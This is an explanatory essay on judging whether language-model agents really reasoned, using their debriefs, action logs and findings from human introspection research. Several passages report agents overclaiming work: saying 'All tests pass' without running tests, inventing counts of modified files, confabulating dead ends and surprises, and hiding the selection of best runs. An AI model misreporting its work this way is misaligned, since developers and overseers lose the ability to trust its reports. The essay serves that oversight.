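# Judging whether language-model agents really reasoned from their own accounts of a task

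## What a debrief is and what it could show

A language-model agent is a program that does a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model specifies. After the task, people can ask the agent what it did, what failed, what surprised it, and what it would do differently. Its account is usually fluent, but may not show anything about how the agent reached its result.

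The question matters in practice because few people read the full record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 records of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) write in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that a software developer tends to hand over a task, step away, come back to a message about what the agent did, perhaps glance at the changed code, and move on.

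### The parts of a run

For example, suppose a shop's billing code has a function that charges a fee for late payment. One of the code's automatic tests pays a bill on the due date and checks that there is no fee. The test fails because the function charges one. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing test.

The model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "read `fees.py`" or "run the tests", and the software around the model (the *harness*, or scaffold) executes the request and returns the result as text. Then the model writes its next message. *When to Intervene?* (2026) puts this loop into one line. Let $g$ be the goal, $\tau_{\leq t}$ everything on record up to step $t$, and $\pi$ the agent's way of choosing. The next action is then a draw

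$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}).$$

The *transcript* is the whole record of the task, including the instructions, the model's messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. Many models write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. The essay *what is reasoning* points out that the model writes this text to a scratchpad in the same way as it writes the answer, and that software then routes it into a separate stream.

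The *action log* is the part of the transcript made up of the tool calls and their results. The agent chooses which calls to make, but the harness records the calls and what they return. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich base their whole method on this, because it lets them check what an agent wrote against a record it did not write.

At the end of a run, the agent sends a *final report*, a closing message on what it did. A *debrief* is the account it then gives in answer to questions. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses a similar account called a "retrospection", a text about a finished attempt, written in light of the recorded interaction. The paper trains models on these accounts and judges the accounts by how well the models do on later tasks. An account could improve later performance and still be wrong about why the agent did what it did.

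### Three questions inside "did it really reason?"

Suppose the agent repairs the late-fee function and, when the developer asks, gives this debrief:

> The test failed because the function charged customers who paid on the due date. I first suspected the time-zone conversion, so I printed both dates, and to my surprise they matched. The fault was the comparison in `fees.py`, which had >= instead of >. I changed it and ran the whole test suite, which passed. Next time I would read the comparison before looking at time zones.

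A developer who wonders whether the agent "really reasoned" could be asking any of three things:

- *Did the agent do the work it reports?* It may not have printed the dates or run the whole suite. Reporting work that the transcript shows the agent did not do is *overclaiming*.
- *Did the stated reasons drive the result?* An explanation is *faithful* if it names what in fact drove the answer or action. A plausible but false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive, is a *confabulation*.
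- *Was the process reasoning at all?* The agent may have recalled a known fix, guessed, or settled on an answer before it looked at anything.

Here are three runs that could stand behind the debrief. All end in the same one-character edit, and the edit is correct.

In the *thorough run*, the agent printed the dates, saw that they matched, changed the comparison and ran the whole test suite. If the dates had differed, it would have repaired the time-zone conversion.

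In the *short run*, the agent read the test and the function, worked out that a payment on the due date satisfies `>=`, made the edit and ran the one failing test. It never printed a date or ran the other tests. The agent invented the time-zone episode and the surprise.

In the *recalled run*, the billing code and its maintainers' later fix are both public, and the fix was in the model's training data. The agent made every call that the debrief mentions, in the right order, but the edit was settled from the start and would have been the same whatever the dates were.

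| Run | Did the agent do the reported work? | Did the stated reasons drive the edit? | Was it reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short | Only in part | The comparison did; the time-zone check never happened | Yes |
| Recalled | Yes | No | No, recall |

The agent in the short run reasoned its way to the fix and then misreported the work, so honesty and reasoning are different things. An account can also be faithful when the agent didn't reason. If the agent in the recalled run had written "I recognised this bug from the project's published fix", its account would have been faithful, but the process would still have been recall.

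Checking the result does not help with any of this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For coding agents, a common check of the outcome is to run the tests. A fix passes if it repairs the failing test without breaking the others, and all three runs would pass.

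The action log is better evidence, but only of what work the agent did. In the short run, the calls that the debrief mentions are missing from the log, and field studies have found reports that don't match the logs. The log can't be used to distinguish the thorough run from the recalled run, because their logs may be identical. Telling those two apart requires an intervention, such as rerunning the task with the time-zone setting changed so that the printed dates really do differ, and checking whether the agent still picks the comparison.

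"Genuine" reasoning, in this functional sense, means that the agent took in evidence, drew intermediate conclusions from it, and would have reached a different result had the evidence been different. This definition concerns how the result depends on the evidence and implies nothing about consciousness. Some research on self-report in models makes the same distinction. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term "internal states" instead of "mental states" because people commonly associate mental states with consciousness.

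### Two sources for an account

When the developer asks for a debrief, the harness normally adds the question to the text of the run and calls the model once more. The debrief is a further draw of the kind in the formula above, from the goal, the record and the question $q$:

$$d \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq T}, q).$$

One source of the model's account is *rereading* the transcript. The transcript contains a call that printed two dates, and the model can report that call just as the developer or a different model could from the same text. Careful rereading is about the best way to establish what work took place, but it is a poor way to establish what drove the edit. The transcript of the recalled run fits the time-zone story perfectly, so a model that rereads it will tell that story without any deceit.

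The other possible source is the model's *own processing*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes (its activations). An agent that could report on these would have what philosophers call *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of knowing whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model with privileged access should describe its own state more accurately than another model that receives the same prompt and output. The result of such a comparison depends heavily on who the outside observer is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a case where a model beats an observer confined to a single conversation but has no advantage over one who can sample the model's choices many times. For debriefs, the natural outside observer is a reader with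 the same transcript.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out what a self-report must satisfy to count as introspection:

- It must be accurate.
- It must be *grounded*: had the internal state been different, the description would have changed with it. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
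- Its dependence on the state must be *internal*, meaning that it must not run through the model's earlier outputs. A model that infers its state by reading back what it wrote does not qualify.
- The model must have registered the state as a state before putting it into words. Lindsey concedes that his experiments support this only indirectly.

The model may write "to my surprise they matched" because the record holds a suspicion followed by a result that contradicts it. That is inference from the text, and it may well be correct. The words would be a report on the agent's own processing only if they depended on something that happened inside the model when the result arrived. The two look the same on the page, and conversation alone can't distinguish them, which is why Lindsey manipulates activations directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the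 evidence that models have such access to their own processing as mixed.

### When the agent no longer has the whole record

An agent can reread its record only if it still has it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long run outgrows it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes two remedies. *Truncation* discards earlier steps, and *compaction* replaces them with a shorter text, often written by a language model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that, either way, the discarded material no longer reaches the model in later steps. If the late-fee fix came early in a day-long session, the agent may have only a line such as "ruled out time zones" left from it at the debrief.

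That line may not record anything that happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries, containing 26,881 entries, from a widely used compaction tool. They checked whether the environment's outputs or the previous summary supported each entry, and found no support for 3.4% of exact identifiers (such as names and values), 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open to-do items. These are upper bounds, because the automatic judge erred on the side of calling entries unsupported. An agent working from the summary cannot tell supported entries from unsupported ones, and Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific summary entry. They studied the agents' actions rather than their later accounts, but a debrief draws on the same text, so an agent could report a decision that only the summary's writer made.

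*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) argues that agents on typical benchmarks can recover much of what compaction removed by rereading files they wrote. An agent that still has its tools could reopen `fees.py` and see the edit. A dead end that left no file, such as one where the agent only printed two dates to the screen, would be harder to recover.

The chain of thought can be lost even in a short run. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, older Claude models keep their reasoning while they are calling tools but lose it when the user sends a new message, such as a debrief question. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. OpenAI's documentation describes a similar change in the GPT-5.6 models, which can by default use available reasoning from earlier turns, while older models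 cannot. The model and its settings therefore determine whether an agent that says "I first suspected the time zone" can draw on its earlier reasoning or only on the tool calls that followed from it.

### What the reader can see

The reader's copy of the transcript is also incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI do not return the raw chain of thought of their hosted models. Anthropic offers at most a summary written by a different model, and many recent models omit even that by default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the full reasoning is included in encrypted form, so someone inspecting the transcript cannot read it. Asking the model for it may not work either, since several Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply.

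A debrief that agrees with the visible reasoning may therefore agree only with another model's paraphrase. In other cases, the reader may have access to reasoning that the agent has lost. The operator of gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, can read the raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop it from the model's context after the final message.

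### Five signs that readers use

With a debrief in hand and perhaps a partial transcript, readers tend to look for five signs that the agent worked its way to the result:

- *Specific evidence*: the account names files, values and outputs, such as the comparison in `fees.py`.
- *Dead ends*: it includes attempts that led nowhere, such as the time-zone check.
- *Surprise*: it marks a point where a result went against expectation.
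- *Self-critique*: it names a fault in the agent's own procedure and a better way to proceed.
- *Agreement with the transcript*: its claims match the calls and results on record.

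## What research on people says about accounts given afterwards

People judge one another's accounts by similar signs. A colleague who names the file, mentions an approach that failed and admits a mistake sounds like someone who did the work. Psychologists have studied whether people can identify the causes of their own behaviour, and whether the content of a statement shows that its author experienced the events.

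### Naming the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report what caused their choices. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. The passers-by chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked whether it could have mattered.

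In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising them doubled how often students gave the intended word (in this case, Tide), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

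An older experiment is closer to an agent's work because it involves solving a problem. In 1931 the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When he asked how they got the idea, one of them, a psychology professor, said that after exhausting everything else he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. His account is vivid and mentions failed attempts, but it leaves out the hint.

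Slightly less than a third of Maier's subjects mentioned the hint under persistent questioning. Some subjects had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of these subjects credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

People can also be unaware that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), in which a well-prepared student argued groups of high-school students out of their views on busing children to integrate schools. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning them that the answers would be checked against the questionnaire they had completed earlier. The students "remembered" opinions much closer to their new ones, and none of them reported that the discussion had changed their position. An honest account can therefore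 leave out an earlier view that the person abandoned.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who have to name a cause judge which causes are plausible, using common beliefs about why people do such things, rather than looking the cause up in memory. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced each judgment. A separate group of observers never saw the file and only guessed how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

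| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what influenced their judgment of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is not evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now use this standard to test models for privileged access. Critics later reanalysed Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with different statistical tests and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own processes.

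Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. Someone who denies that position mattered may only want to avoid looking silly. The factor the experimenters varied may also have been one of several causes, so a person who named a different cause could have been right. Nisbett and Wilson claim only that people often fail to report accurately when asked seconds or minutes later, not that people never could.

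### When reports deserve trust

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes a model of why some reports are accurate and others aren't. In this model, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, and the person can say them aloud. Some of them pass into long-term memory, and the person can retrieve them later, with gaps and errors. Steps that practice has made automatic bypass short-term memory, so the person can't report them. When asked for something that isn't in memory, the person infers an answer and may not realise they are inferring it.

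On this model, the best reports are about one particular attempt and are given while thinking aloud or straight after a short task. Thinking aloud may slow people down slightly but should not change the course of their thinking. Asking them to explain themselves can change it, because they must then attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. In card-sorting experiments by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated their rule on every trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

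Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review asked questions that people could not answer from memory. In one, people took electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill, and an interviewer asked why they had taken more shock than average. They had not been comparing themselves with other people during the shocks, so they had no comparison to remember. People also cannot answer from memory when asked what they would do in different circumstances, as in the standard debrief question "What would you do differently?" Even a person who answers it well is thinking about the task afresh rather than remembering their earlier thinking.

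They also point to a neglected detail in Maier's results. The people who did not remember the hint were those who said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

The wording of the question matters too. Suppose a human programmer repaired the late-fee function, and a colleague wants to know whether she first suspected the time zone. If he asks "Did you suspect the time zone?", she could say yes without remembering anything. It would be better to ask "Did you suspect anything else first?" Her account is better evidence still if she mentions the time zone unprompted, provided that it is relevant to the problem and fits the other evidence of how she solved it. Ericsson and Simon also cite the psychologist Duncker's warning that such accounts are relatively reliable for what they contain, but not for what they omit.

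The two positions disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they were attending to, what they planned and what intermediate results they reached, but deny that people can observe one of these things causing another. A person could say "I first suspected the time-zone conversion" from memory, but even a person may have to infer the cause in "I looked at the comparison because the dates matched".

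### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that people can explain choices they never made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting every form of detection, including in a later interview. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

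After a swap, some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Raters who did not know which statements followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. Neither these scores nor the length of the statements differed between real and swapped choices. People questioned their own motives in only 5% of the statements that followed a swap, but this was still more often than after a real choice, even though readers tend to take such doubt as a sign of honesty.

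Other experiments have found the same effect with different materials. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas. People noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones.

However, people who say nothing may still have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version with colour photographs, no card tricks, and five seconds to look at each result. Their 41 participants reported 56% of 328 swaps immediately. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants picked out most of the others from a sheet of all the pairs, which brought the total to 92%. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not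 report. Similarly, in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents detected the swap at once, but more than half did when the researchers asked later.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are less blind to their own choices than earlier work suggested, but this doesn't make people's explanations more trustworthy. Of the ten people who never reported a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. People can therefore give reasons for a choice they know they didn't make when a question presupposes that they made it. "What surprised you?" similarly presupposes a surprise, so it could get an answer even if there was none.

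### Judging a statement by its content

In court, a statement is sometimes the only evidence of what happened. *Criteria-based content analysis* (CBCA) is a checklist of 19 features that psychologists first used to assess children's allegations of sexual abuse. It rests on the hypothesis that statements about real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. Five of the criteria resemble the signs that readers look for in a debrief:

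- *Amount of detail*: the witness describes particular places, times, objects and actions.
- *Unexpected complications*: something interrupts the events or goes wrong.
- *Spontaneous corrections*: the witness amends the story without prompting.
- *Admitted gaps in memory*: the witness says that he or she can't remember something.
- *Doubts about one's own account*: the witness concedes that part of it may be wrong or sound unlikely.

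The reasoning is that making up a story takes effort, so liars keep their stories simple. Liars also want to look credible, so they avoid admitting mistakes and gaps.

*Reality monitoring* draws on research into how people tell memories of real events apart from things they only imagined. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, places and times, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of thinking, such as "I must have been tired".

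The *verifiability approach* is based on how liars choose details. They want to include detail to be convincing, but worry that someone will check it, so they prefer details that nobody can check. Assessors therefore count the checkable details, such as a card payment or a meeting with a named person.

Oberlader and colleagues pooled 56 studies of CBCA and reality monitoring and found that true statements scored, on average, about one standard deviation higher than invented ones (g = 1.03). The two methods did equally well. For children's statements, Amado, Arce and Fariña found an effect of δ = 0.79 for the total CBCA score and effects in the expected direction for every criterion.

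These effects are large for psychology, but an assessor relying on them would still make many errors. Suppose the scores of true and invented statements follow bell curves of equal width, and the assessor draws the line halfway between their peaks. With an effect of 1.03, the assessor would misjudge about 30% of each kind. If 10 of 100 statements were invented, the assessor would flag 7 of those and also 27 true ones, so about four out of five flagged statements would be true.

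Results also vary widely around these averages, and published results may be too favourable. *Validity Of Content-Based Techniques For Credibility Assessment* (2021) reports that meta-analytic methods can produce false-positive rates of up to 100% when the data are biased. After correcting for bias in a set of 71 studies, it still found that both techniques separate true from invented statements, but could not determine precisely how well.

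Coaching weakens the criteria further. The checklist is public, and liars scored higher when experimenters explained it to them beforehand. In some experiments they scored as high as people who told the truth. Coaching helps less with checkable details such as receipts, because knowing that an assessor wants a receipt doesn't help a liar who has none.

### What carries over to language models

CBCA and reality monitoring are based on the assumptions that inventing detail takes effort and that experience leaves richer memories than imagination does. There is no reason to assume either about a language model. It produces a sentence by the same kind of computation whether the sentence is true or false, so "I printed both dates" takes no more work to write in the short run, where it is false, than in the thorough run. Its training data also include many honest accounts of work, such as bug reports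 and engineers' write-ups of failures. These are full of wrong turns, surprises and admissions of error, and a model that has trained on them can reproduce the pattern without being coached.

The transcript causes a further problem, because an agent that can reread it can give exact file names and outputs even if they had no influence on its answer. The nearest human case is someone who watched an event on video. *Are the reality criteria valid to classify and to discriminate between memories* compared the memories of people who had done this with those of people who had lived through the event. Some criteria did not distinguish the two kinds of memory, or even gave the opposite result to the one expected.

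The amount of detail in an account therefore shows little by itself, because an agent can easily invent details or copy true ones from the log. Spontaneous corrections also show little. When a person says "no, wait, it was the other file", they may have remembered it while talking. A model may write the same words because it has reread the log or because people write that way. If the correction matches the log, the corrected statement is more likely to be true, but it doesn't show how the agent reached its result.

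In the choice-blindness experiment, participants' doubts about their own accounts were a poor guide to whether those accounts were wrong. An agent's doubts could still be useful if they were more common where its account is wrong, but a reader would have to establish that for the particular model.

Unexpected complications in an account are still of some use as evidence, because a real one usually leaves a trace in the action log. The log would show a failed test or a check that ruled out a suspected cause, but it has no record of the invented time-zone check in the short run. A suspicion that the agent never acted on would also leave no trace.

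Admitted gaps in an agent's account also keep some value when the harness has cut or summarised the record. An agent left with only the line "ruled out time zones" lacks the details and should admit it. The reader can check the admission against the text the agent still had. If the agent had the whole transcript, "I don't remember" would suggest careless reading or a habit picked up from human accounts.

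The verifiability approach can be adapted to models by checking the details in an account instead of counting them. Counting checkable details works on people because liars avoid giving them, but there is no reason to expect the same caution from a model. The action log makes checking far easier than it is with most human witnesses. A debrief that names ten files is no better than one that names two, unless the log shows that the agent opened them. Even a perfect match with the log establishes only that the work took place, as the recalled run shows.

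The older research on causes is more useful than the content criteria for judging what drove the result. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers makes no assumption about human memory, so it applies directly to models. If another model given the same transcript guesses the same reason for the fix, plausible inference from the text is enough to account for the agent's explanation. Researchers have since also used Nisbett and Wilson's experimental method on models, varying one factor and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

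Ericsson and Simon's conclusions apply less directly to models. A chain of thought looks like thinking aloud, but they trusted thinking aloud because of a theory of human short-term memory, and a model does not work in the same way. Researchers have to test on models themselves whether the chain of thought drives the answer. Ericsson and Simon's advice about questions still applies. If a developer asks "Did you check the time zone?", the question adds the time zone to the text from which the model composes its answer. A mention of the time zone in the debrief is then weaker evidence that the model checked it than a mention in reply to "What did you do?" would be.

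## Reading the account: detail, dead ends and surprise

A reader can turn three of the five signs into questions with definite answers:

- *Detail*: Does the account name a file, value or error message that someone can check and that the task prompt did not supply?
- *Dead ends*: Does it name an attempt that failed, why it failed, and what the agent changed next?
- *Surprise*: Did the agent put an expectation on record before the observation, and did its behaviour change afterwards?

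A sign is *mentioned* if it appears in the account. A mentioned sign is *confirmed* if the transcript bears it out and *contradicted* if the transcript rules it out. Some claims stay open because the transcript can't settle them.

No study appears to have validated any of these three signs for agents. Doing so would require comparing how often each sign appears in accounts of runs where the agent reasoned and runs where it didn't. Existing research covers narrower questions, such as whether the details in reports are true and whether agents change course after an unexpected result.

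### Detail

Details that appear in the prompt are not evidence that the agent reasoned, because it can repeat them without doing any work. If the developer wrote that a test in `fees.py` was failing, an account that names `fees.py` adds no evidence. A date that the agent printed during the run is different, because the agent had to either obtain it or make it up.

Agents do make such things up. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session of twelve reads and commands. Every command was a text search over the test files, and the agent never ran a test. Other agents gave exact counts, such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, when the log contained only a handful of writes.

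An agent can also name a real file but invent a claim about it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produced accurate tables from result files but, in the same confident tone, gave a false description of what an existing script did. This is a single session, but it shows why a reader can't assume that the rest of an account is true because parts of it are accurate.

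Perhaps more often, an account draws a false conclusion from true details. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The tests and the push were real, but the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the user needed. In another case, the agent assured the user that a rebuilt plugin would start normally after it started in 19 milliseconds in a test. The test had used a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

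Searching the transcript for a reported value is too weak a check. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Searching only for the value would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

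The reader therefore has to find the call that returned the value, check that it measured what the account claims, and check when it ran. If the agent printed the two dates only after it had edited the comparison, the dates can't have led it to the edit.

But a failed search doesn't prove that a detail is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around each number with the possible sources. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but also most of the claims it didn't certify (57% in one sample and 72% in another).

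A detail can pass all these checks and still have had no influence on the result, as in the recalled run.

### Dead ends

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, give a good example of a dead end with all three parts on record: the failed attempt, the reason and the change. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. One builder submitted a version that scored zero on all 50 practice questions. It worked out that its calls lacked an authorisation header that the original code had sent, and restored it in the next version along with some other changes. The finished agent scored 46 on questions the builder had never seen, compared with 18 for the original.

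A failed attempt suggests reasoning when its result changes what the agent does next. For example, once an agent knows that two dates match, it has no reason to keep adjusting the time-zone conversion. If it does, it has not used the result. The failure alone is not a sign of reasoning, because an agent that made random edits until the test passed would have more dead ends than one that thought about the problem, and it could report every one of them truthfully.

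Agents often fail to use such results. In eight of the *AgentSWE* runs, a builder received feedback naming a rule its code had broken, and all eight delivered code that still broke it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents made small adjustments when evidence went against their hypotheses, but never rethought the approach or started over. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It freezes a run right after the error so that every model faces the same failure.

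Dead ends are also easy to fake, because a model can imitate the engineers' write-ups in its training data. Even when a failure is real, an agent can misdescribe it. One of the builders in *AgentSWE* reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own records contained scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

To check a dead end, the reader looks for the failed edit or call, then for the error or result that the account gives as the reason, and then at the agent's next action. Invented attempts usually fail the first check. Blind trial and error passes the first two checks but tends to fail the third, because the next attempt is unrelated to the reason for the failure.

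The absence of dead ends in an account is weak evidence about whether the agent reasoned, because its first idea may have been right or it may have left its failures out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a case study in which research agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all.

### Surprise

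An agent can write "to my surprise" after rereading its transcript, or with no basis at all. The question is therefore whether the agent recorded an expectation *before* the result arrived. In the late-fee case, this could be a message just before the print call, such as "The conversion probably moves the payment to the next day".

Sometimes the expectation will have been in a chain of thought that the reader can't see, which leaves the claim unconfirmed but doesn't contradict it. Printing the dates is weak evidence that the agent thought they might differ, but an agent could also print them routinely.

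In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on unexpected information. They left the complete solution to each task where the agent could come across it. In command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, agents displayed documentation for a command that returned the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but no model used the command in more than 6.3% of attempts.

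With a larger reasoning budget, one model's rate of using the solution rose from 11% to 37% on the command-line tasks but stayed near zero on AppWorld. The study covered only a few models, none of them among the strongest available now. Some agents may also have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. Still, *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which did not plant solutions, similarly found that many agents overlooked unexpected changes in their environment, such as a web page that had not finished loading.

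An agent can therefore come across something unexpected, carry on as before, and later describe the event as a surprise. Comparing its next few actions with its earlier plan would reveal this. The comparison would not catch the agent in the recalled run, because that agent could write down a suspicion, print the dates and still make the edit it had already planned.

### Surprisal

Information theory has a measure of how unexpected an observation is. The *surprisal* of an observation $o$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand:

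$$s(o) = -\log_2 p(o \mid \text{record so far}).$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, so the surprisal of a tool's whole output is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

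Suppose the agent in the thorough run gave a 10% probability to the output in which the dates match. The surprisal is then 3.3 bits. If the agent in the recalled run recognised the bug and gave the same output a 90% probability, the surprisal is only 0.15 bits, and "to my surprise" would be hard to believe. This measure is appealing because it does not depend on anything the agent wrote in the debrief.

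It has several limits:

- *Random text has high surprisal.* If the output includes an eight-digit hexadecimal request number, the number alone adds about 32 bits, although it has nothing to do with the bug.
- *Wording matters.* The same fact has a different surprisal when the tool prints "True" than when it prints two dates in an unusual format.
- *The reader needs the model's probabilities.* A transcript doesn't contain them. Running the text through a different model would measure what that model expected.
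- *A high value doesn't show that the observation had any effect.* The model may have found a result improbable and still ignored it.

The first two limits matter less if a researcher compares two outputs that differ only in the relevant fact, such as one where the dates match and one where they differ, both in the same format. No study appears to have compared surprisal with agents' own statements that something surprised them.

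Researchers have more often measured *entropy*, the average surprisal the model expects from its next token. Entropy is high when the model is unsure which token comes next, whereas surprisal depends on which token actually appears. An unsure agent may see one of several results it considered plausible, and a confident agent may see one it had almost ruled out.

### Do "aha" and "wait" mark a change of course?

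Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, often write "Wait" or "let me reconsider" partway through. These phrases look like surprise recorded as it happens. Researchers have studied them, mostly on puzzles and mathematics, far more closely than anything agents write in debriefs.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collected more than a million chains of thought, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models released in 2024. They used another model to label the ones in which the model dropped one strategy for another. Only 6.3% contained such a change. On mathematics problems, the smallest model was right in 14% of the attempts with a change and 33% of those without. Some of this gap arises because models change course more often on hard problems, but a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after comparing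 attempts at the same problem. On crossword clues, attempts with a change were right more often, though this difference could have been due to chance after the same adjustment.

Reconsidering can still help. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the model to reconsider and try again, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected about 51,000 wrong answers but changed about 24,000 right answers to wrong ones.

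*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what reasoning models write after reaching a first answer. Across eight models, more than 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The passages used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

If these phrases are important to a model's reasoning, removing them should hurt its performance. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevented models from writing words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and reports shorter reasoning with acceptable performance. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocked "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. In those places the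 model mostly went on to confirm what it had already written, and blocking the word shortened the output without hurting performance.

The phrases do carry some information, though. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) found that they go together with expressions of uncertainty, and that on complex problems, models that used them were less likely to get stuck in repetition or loops.

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a phrase in an arrangement of pictures and characters. They marked every place where a model seemed to reconsider, whether through a phrase, a failed check or a new candidate answer. They counted a marked place as a real revision only if something identifiable had triggered a change in the core of the model's earlier view and the model had tied the change to evidence.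 Between 15% and 67% of the marked places qualified, depending on the model. Even when a model explicitly noticed a conflict, it failed to make an effective revision afterwards in 33–67% of cases.

The differences between models in *AhaPro* are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of real revisions, but its recorded reasoning averages about 105 characters per puzzle, compared with over 19,000 for Kimi K3. OpenAI does not return the raw chain of thought, and a short summary may leave out the false starts and empty phrases that lower the share for other models.

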